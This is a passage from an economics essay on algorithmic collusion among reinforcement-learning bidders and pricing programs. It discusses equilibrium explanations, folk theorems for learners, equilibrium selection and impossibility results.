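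So this kind of equilibrium allows low bids in the first-price auction without feedback but rules them out in the second-price auction and in the first-price auction with feedback. The simulations followed the same pattern. Adding bids that can never win also makes 0.05 a possible resting point, because a bidder who wins half the time at 0.05 may then believe that the rival often bids too low to win. When Banchio and Skrzypacz added such bids, their learners ended at the lowest winning bid more often.

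This account matches the results better than either of the original predictions, but it was devised after the results were known. It allows any shared first-price bid from 0.10 upwards, so it can't explain why average revenue was 0.24. Q-learners don't hold beliefs about their rivals, so the belief about B is only a way of describing an estimate that is too low. A bidder that keeps experimenting will also eventually find that 0.35 wins every time. The account therefore fits the end of the million-round runs, when exploration had almost stopped, better than the continuing cycles of the 100-million-round runs.

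### Equilibrium between algorithms

One can also look for equilibrium in the choice of software. Two owners each choose a bidding program once, and the programs then bid for them. In an equilibrium of this larger game, neither owner would earn more by switching programs.

If owners can choose any program, an equilibrium between programs is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, because each program is a strategy in that game. The folk theorem therefore still applies, and grim trigger is one of the programs available. Unlike a player in the ordinary repeated game, an owner is committed to the program's actions, so a threat can work even if the owner would regret having to carry it out.

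*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, by Arunachaleswaran and co-authors, shows that such an equilibrium can also keep prices high without any threat. Two sellers with no costs face a buyer who will pay up to 1. Seller A draws its price at random in every round, with a probability of 0.37/p of charging p or more, for any p from 0.37 to 1. B earns about 0.37 on average at any price in this range, because a higher price sells proportionally less often. A slight change in A's distribution makes a price just below 1 B's best reply. A then sells whenever its price is lower than B's, and also earns about 0.37 on average.

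B doesn't need to know A's distribution, because a learning program can find the best reply. Suppose B uses a program with no swap regret, meaning that in the long run it couldn't have gained by replacing every use of one price with another. Hartline reports that, in the long run, a rival can earn no more against such a program than it would by committing to the best fixed mix of actions. For seller A, that mix earns 0.37, which A already gets. B already earns the most it can against A's mix. So if both owners care about long-run averages, neither gains by changing programs.

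This equilibrium involves one program that learns and one that doesn't, whereas Banchio and Skrzypacz gave both bidders the same Q-learner and didn't ask whether an owner would have chosen it. *Collusion by mistake* reported that better software can exploit simple learners, so two owners who both choose such Q-learners may well not be in equilibrium.

In *Algorithmic collusion under competitive design* (2025), two companies can choose only the settings of their Q-learning programs. They choose at the same time, and then the programs play a game from a class that includes first-price and second-price auctions. If the companies' machines have limited capacity, every Nash equilibrium of the two-stage game involves some collusion. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) reaches a similar result in a model in which sellers choose algorithms that respond quickly to each other's prices. Prices in that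 model settle above the competitive level because each seller can easily learn how the rival's algorithm responds.

These equilibrium theories do predict collusion between algorithms. But the 2025 result predicts at least some collusion in both auction formats, so it doesn't explain the difference between them either. It also applies only where the owners choose their algorithms' settings strategically, which nobody did in the auction simulations.

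### A folk theorem for learners

The folk theorem concerns players who already know their equilibrium strategies. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a version for players who learn. These players are Q-learners that remember a fixed number of recent rounds and reduce their learning rate as they gain experience with each action.

The first step of the proof is to find equilibria that such learners could represent. For any feasible payoffs above the minmax level (calculated without randomisation), sufficiently patient players with a long enough memory have a strict subgame-perfect equilibrium with almost exactly those payoffs. In a strict equilibrium, every deviation leaves the deviating player worse off.

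The second step shows that learners can stay at this equilibrium. Each equilibrium corresponds to a table of correct estimates. If the learners' estimates start close enough to that table and their learning rates are small enough, the equilibrium action always remains the highest-rated one, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. This is because in a strict equilibrium there is a gap between the best action and the next best, so small errors don't change which action is rated highest. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues obtain similar results for a family of gradient learners, which gradually shift probability towards more profitable actions.

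The result is local. Learners who start near a collusive equilibrium will probably stay there, but the same is true of any strict competitive equilibrium, and the theorem doesn't determine which of them learners will approach from ordinary starting values. The simulations by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that learners who start from scratch seldom reach a full equilibrium of either kind. The theorem therefore leaves learners with the same wide range of possible outcomes as the folk theorem, but the outcome depends on their initial estimates rather than on which equilibrium the players expect.

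It also doesn't account for low bids by learners without memory. A strategy that ignores the past can be part of a strict equilibrium only if it repeats a strict static equilibrium, and in the auction that means bidding 0.95.

### A learning rule that selects an equilibrium

Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, go beyond local results. Their players hold explicit beliefs about how their rivals respond to recent events. Learning takes place in long blocks of rounds, during which nobody changes strategy:

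1. Each player follows a strategy that is nearly a best reply to their beliefs, with a little randomness.
2. At the end of the block, a player may test those beliefs statistically against what they observed.
3. A player whose beliefs fail the test draws new ones at random.
4. A player whose beliefs pass usually keeps them, but occasionally draws new ones anyway. The higher the player's payoff, the less often this happens.

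The test eliminates states in which a player is badly wrong about the others, so the states that remain are approximate equilibria. The occasional redraws then make some of these equilibria last longer than others. Suppose that a player with a total discounted payoff of v redraws with probability 0.01^v. In a competitive equilibrium that gives both players 1, each redraws in one test out of 100. In a collusive equilibrium that gives both 2, each redraws in one out of 10,000. An unequal equilibrium that gives one player 4 and the other 0.5 is the least stable, because the second player redraws in one test out of ten.

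Wang and Wu prove that as these redraws and the testing errors become vanishingly rare, the players spend almost all their time in equilibria that maximise the lowest payoff. In a repeated quantity market, this criterion leads to collusion. If the firms are patient enough, remember enough and observe each other's output accurately enough, some learning settings ensure that every stochastically stable outcome gives each firm more than the lowest static-equilibrium profit. If the firms are identical, their profits can come close to the highest they could earn by producing equal outputs. A longer memory never reduces the lowest payoff the players expect in the selected equilibria, because a player with a long memory can ignore part of it.

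Here equilibrium theory and the learning rule together explain collusion. The equilibria determine which outcomes can last, and the redraws select among them. Changing the redraw rule for one player can shift the outcome in that player's favour, even though the game and its equilibria stay the same. Xu and Zhao also look for stochastically stable states, but their learners, which have no memory and experiment at a rate that doesn't depend on profit, end up competing.

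In the auction with public bids, the lower of the two payoffs can be at most 0.475 a round, which both bidders get by bidding 0.05. The criterion would therefore favour nearly full collusion in both formats if the bidders were patient and had memory. This prediction can be tested on learners that work as Wang and Wu describe, but commercial software may not work that way. Wang and Wu's players need to know the payoffs of the game, change strategy only between blocks, and, in the repeated-game version, restart the game many times within a block. The number of histories to track also grows quickly with memory. Wang and Wu acknowledge these limits and leave a more practical version to future work.

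### Why no rule can be relied on to find equilibrium

Several results show that no sensible learning rule leads to Nash equilibrium in every game, so a departure from equilibrium is not always the result of bad software.

The best-known result, from 2003, is by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell. They call a learning rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments don't depend on the other players' payoffs. Q-learning is uncoupled, and so is almost any program a firm could run without knowing its rivals' costs. As Hartline and colleagues summarise the result, no uncoupled process guarantees that play settles on a Nash equilibrium in every game. It applies to processes that adjust smoothly in continuous time. Hartline and colleagues also show that when learners respond gradually to small differences in payoff, their average play over many separate rounds stays a fixed distance away from every Nash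 equilibrium in some games.

Under these theorems, learners can still reach an equilibrium in two cases. The first is when they guess a strategy, test it and jump to another if it fails, though this search may take exponentially long. Wang and Wu's belief-testing players learn in a similar way. The second is when the game itself is simple enough for the learners to solve, as first-price auctions with fixed values are for mean-based learners.

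John Nachbar found a different obstacle in 1997, for players who form beliefs about each other's strategies and choose the best reply to those beliefs. Each player can learn to predict the rival if the rival's strategy is among those the player considers possible. But the best reply to a wide range of possible strategies is often more complicated than any of them. If both players consider the same kinds of strategy and both optimise, each may use one that the other never considered. Under fairly general conditions, the players can't be sure of both predicting well and optimising.

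The impossibility results matter for the general argument because they mean that an economist who expects learners to play a Nash equilibrium has to give a reason specific to the game and the learning rule. They don't explain the low first-price bids, because the auction's static equilibrium is easy to find and many uncoupled rules find it.

### The version of the claim that survives

The argument shows only that the stage-game payoffs and the players' discount factor aren't enough to predict which auction format will lead to more collusion between learning algorithms. The forecaster also needs to know what feedback the learners get, how they use it, how they explore and how long they will run. With that information, some equilibrium concepts become useful again, as the calculation with mistaken beliefs suggests.

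Stronger evidence against repeated-game theory comes from simulations where the theory makes a definite prediction. When players give no weight to the future, the only equilibria of the repeated game are repetitions of static ones. Yet Asker and colleagues' asynchronous learners and Waltman and Kaymak's firms both kept prices high under that condition. These results contradicted the theory's prediction for as long as the simulations ran, unlike the auction results at γ = 0.99.

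People in laboratory experiments, by contrast, almost stopped cooperating with experience when cooperation wasn't an equilibrium. Collusion at a discount factor (γ) of zero may therefore be a useful sign that a program has learned too little about its alternatives. An auctioneer with access to bidders' software could check for this by setting γ to zero, running the programs against each other again and seeing whether bids stay low.
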